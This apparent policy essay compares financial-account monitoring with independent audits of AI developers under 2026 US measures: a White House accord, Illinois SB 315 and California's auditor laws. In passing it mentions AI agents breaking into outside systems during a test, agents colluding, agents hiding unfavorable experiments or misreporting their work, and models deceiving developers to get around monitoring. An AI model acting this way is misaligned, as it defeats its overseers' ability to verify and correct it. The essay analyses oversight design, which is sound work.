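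Stolen credentials are a more serious worry when the reporter is an AI system, since agents have already broken into an outside company's computers during a test. An agent that got into the monitor's system could replace the bank's figures with its own. The risk is smaller if banks send their records to the monitor than if the monitor keeps passwords that someone could steal. The bank can also attach a digital signature, a code that only the bank can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The monitor should check the signature on a separate machine and telephone the bank about a few randomly chosen balances each month. These measures would not help if someone had broken into the bank's own systems.

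Privacy is a fair complaint because bank transactions reveal who a company's customers are and what its workers earn. Futures regulators have a reasonable compromise, in which the daily feed carries only balances and the bank supplies details when an official asks. The bicycle company's monitor could receive totals every day and ask for individual payments only after an alert. However, daily totals can hide a revealing payment, such as one to the owner's other company.

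The volume of records would be manageable. With 250 business days a year, the company's two banks and its processor would send 750 daily records, and the payroll provider would send another 26. If 2 percent of these 776 records raised an alert and each alert took an hour, an employee would spend about 16 hours a year on them. Setting up the connections could cost more than that work, judging by the CFTC's estimates for new acknowledgment letters. A business with one employee and a few thousand dollars in the bank would do better to have its owner check the banking app every week.

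Oversight is harder if the bank writes its replies with the same AI model the company uses. The model might repeat the company's mistake or, in principle, cooperate with the company's agents. Suppose a model misreads one statement in ten. Two unrelated models would both misread the same statement about once in a hundred times, but two copies of the same model might do so once in ten, in which case the second copy would catch almost none of the first's mistakes.

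The best reply to this objection is that a bank doesn't need a language model to report a balance, because ordinary software can copy the figure from its ledger and send it. Banks are more likely to use a model to answer the monitor's follow-up questions, so those calls should go to a person who looks at the ledger. The overlapping records also help, because the processor's figure would have to be wrong by the same amount for a false balance to go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another in the July incident, but there is no comparable evidence of agents at a bank and its client colluding. The objection would be much stronger if banks let models write to the ledger.

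The hardest objection to answer is that no outsider records some of the facts an overseer needs. People outside an organization ordinarily don't know whether an agent threw away an unfavorable experiment or why it chose one supplier over another. The overseer can arrange for an outside record in advance. For example, she can require the agent's messages and tool use to be sent as they happen to storage at another company, where the agent can add entries but not change them. She can also have someone else hold a test's questions and score the answers. Such a record would show what the agent did and wrote, and whether it later gave a different account, but not whether its written reasoning was honest. It would also miss anything the agent did on a system not connected to the storage.

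### What the measures of 2026 require

The American laws and pledges of 2026 mostly concern companies that develop AI models, not shops that agents run. But overseeing developers poses a similar problem, because a developer holds most of the evidence about its own systems and may depend on those systems for some of it. Having an outside auditor read the records herself, rather than a summary the developer prepared, therefore matters as much as having an audit at all.

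On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the president called the approach "self-policing."

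The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team tests whether the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and a committee of the company's board receives both reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

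The accord lets companies choose whether the external auditor reads their records directly or reads company summaries. The chain of reports also ends at the company's own board, so a regulator or customer would learn what the auditor found only if the company published it. By comparison, NFA could learn a broker's balance whether or not the broker's directors wanted it to.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. DLA Piper (2026) called it the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement, though members of Congress had circulated a draft federal bill and other independent audit proposals were under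 consideration.

The Act protects the auditor's independence in some important ways. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor also has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, so she has more to work from than a company summary.

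But the auditor still gets the materials from the developer, which may require her to read them on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or keeping copies. Those restrictions can protect trade secrets, but they also make it harder for her to compare a document with an outside record later, or to show that somebody changed it after her visit. The audit provisions do not require a cloud company or other outsider to answer her questions. A careful auditor would still ask for the cloud company's bills, with the developer's agreement.

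The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Under the Act, any unredacted reports the state holds are exempt from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain some. For now, an official who doubts a redacted passage has to ask the company about it, much as NFA's staff asked Peregrine.

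The Act also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. It defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that repeated a false safety result from its own model could escape liability if it had good reason to believe the result. Much will depend on how much checking counts as reasonable, but the defense should be harder to use for a developer that had never compared its model's reports with an independent record.

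Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 72 hours from when they have reasonable grounds to believe this happened. A developer can report only what it has noticed, and it judges for itself whether the case is serious enough. The Illinois Act also gives members of the public a way to report incidents to the state and recognizes reports from employees who work on safety. These are the Act's clearest ways to bypass the company, although they depend on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to report it.

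California will regulate AI auditors under two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who offers audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register from January 2029. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous twelve months. Auditors can also apply for a higher, voluntary status as an Independent Verification Organization.

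These rules would have excluded some poor auditors, and a ten-year file would help anyone who later had to reconstruct what the auditor saw. But they don't require any company to have an audit, although having one may reduce its legal liability. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework," in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Registration addresses who does the audit, but an honest, well-qualified auditor can still receive her evidence from the company, as Peregrine's accountant did.

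Nine days later, Newsom ordered state officials to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organizations on site at leading AI companies, according to Mondaq. Of these measures, on-site placement comes closest to a direct channel, because an evaluator who works at the company every day could watch tests as they run and ask employees questions without waiting for an annual audit.

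An embedded evaluator can work inside the company and still depend on it for evidence, as the investigators of OpenAI's July incident did at its offices. She would need her own read-only access to the logs, starting before any incident, and a copy of them outside the company that neither its staff nor its agents could change. She would also need the right to report to the state without the company's approval. If California's officials write rules for embedded evaluators, they could adapt the wording of the acknowledgment letter, which already covers examination and consent.
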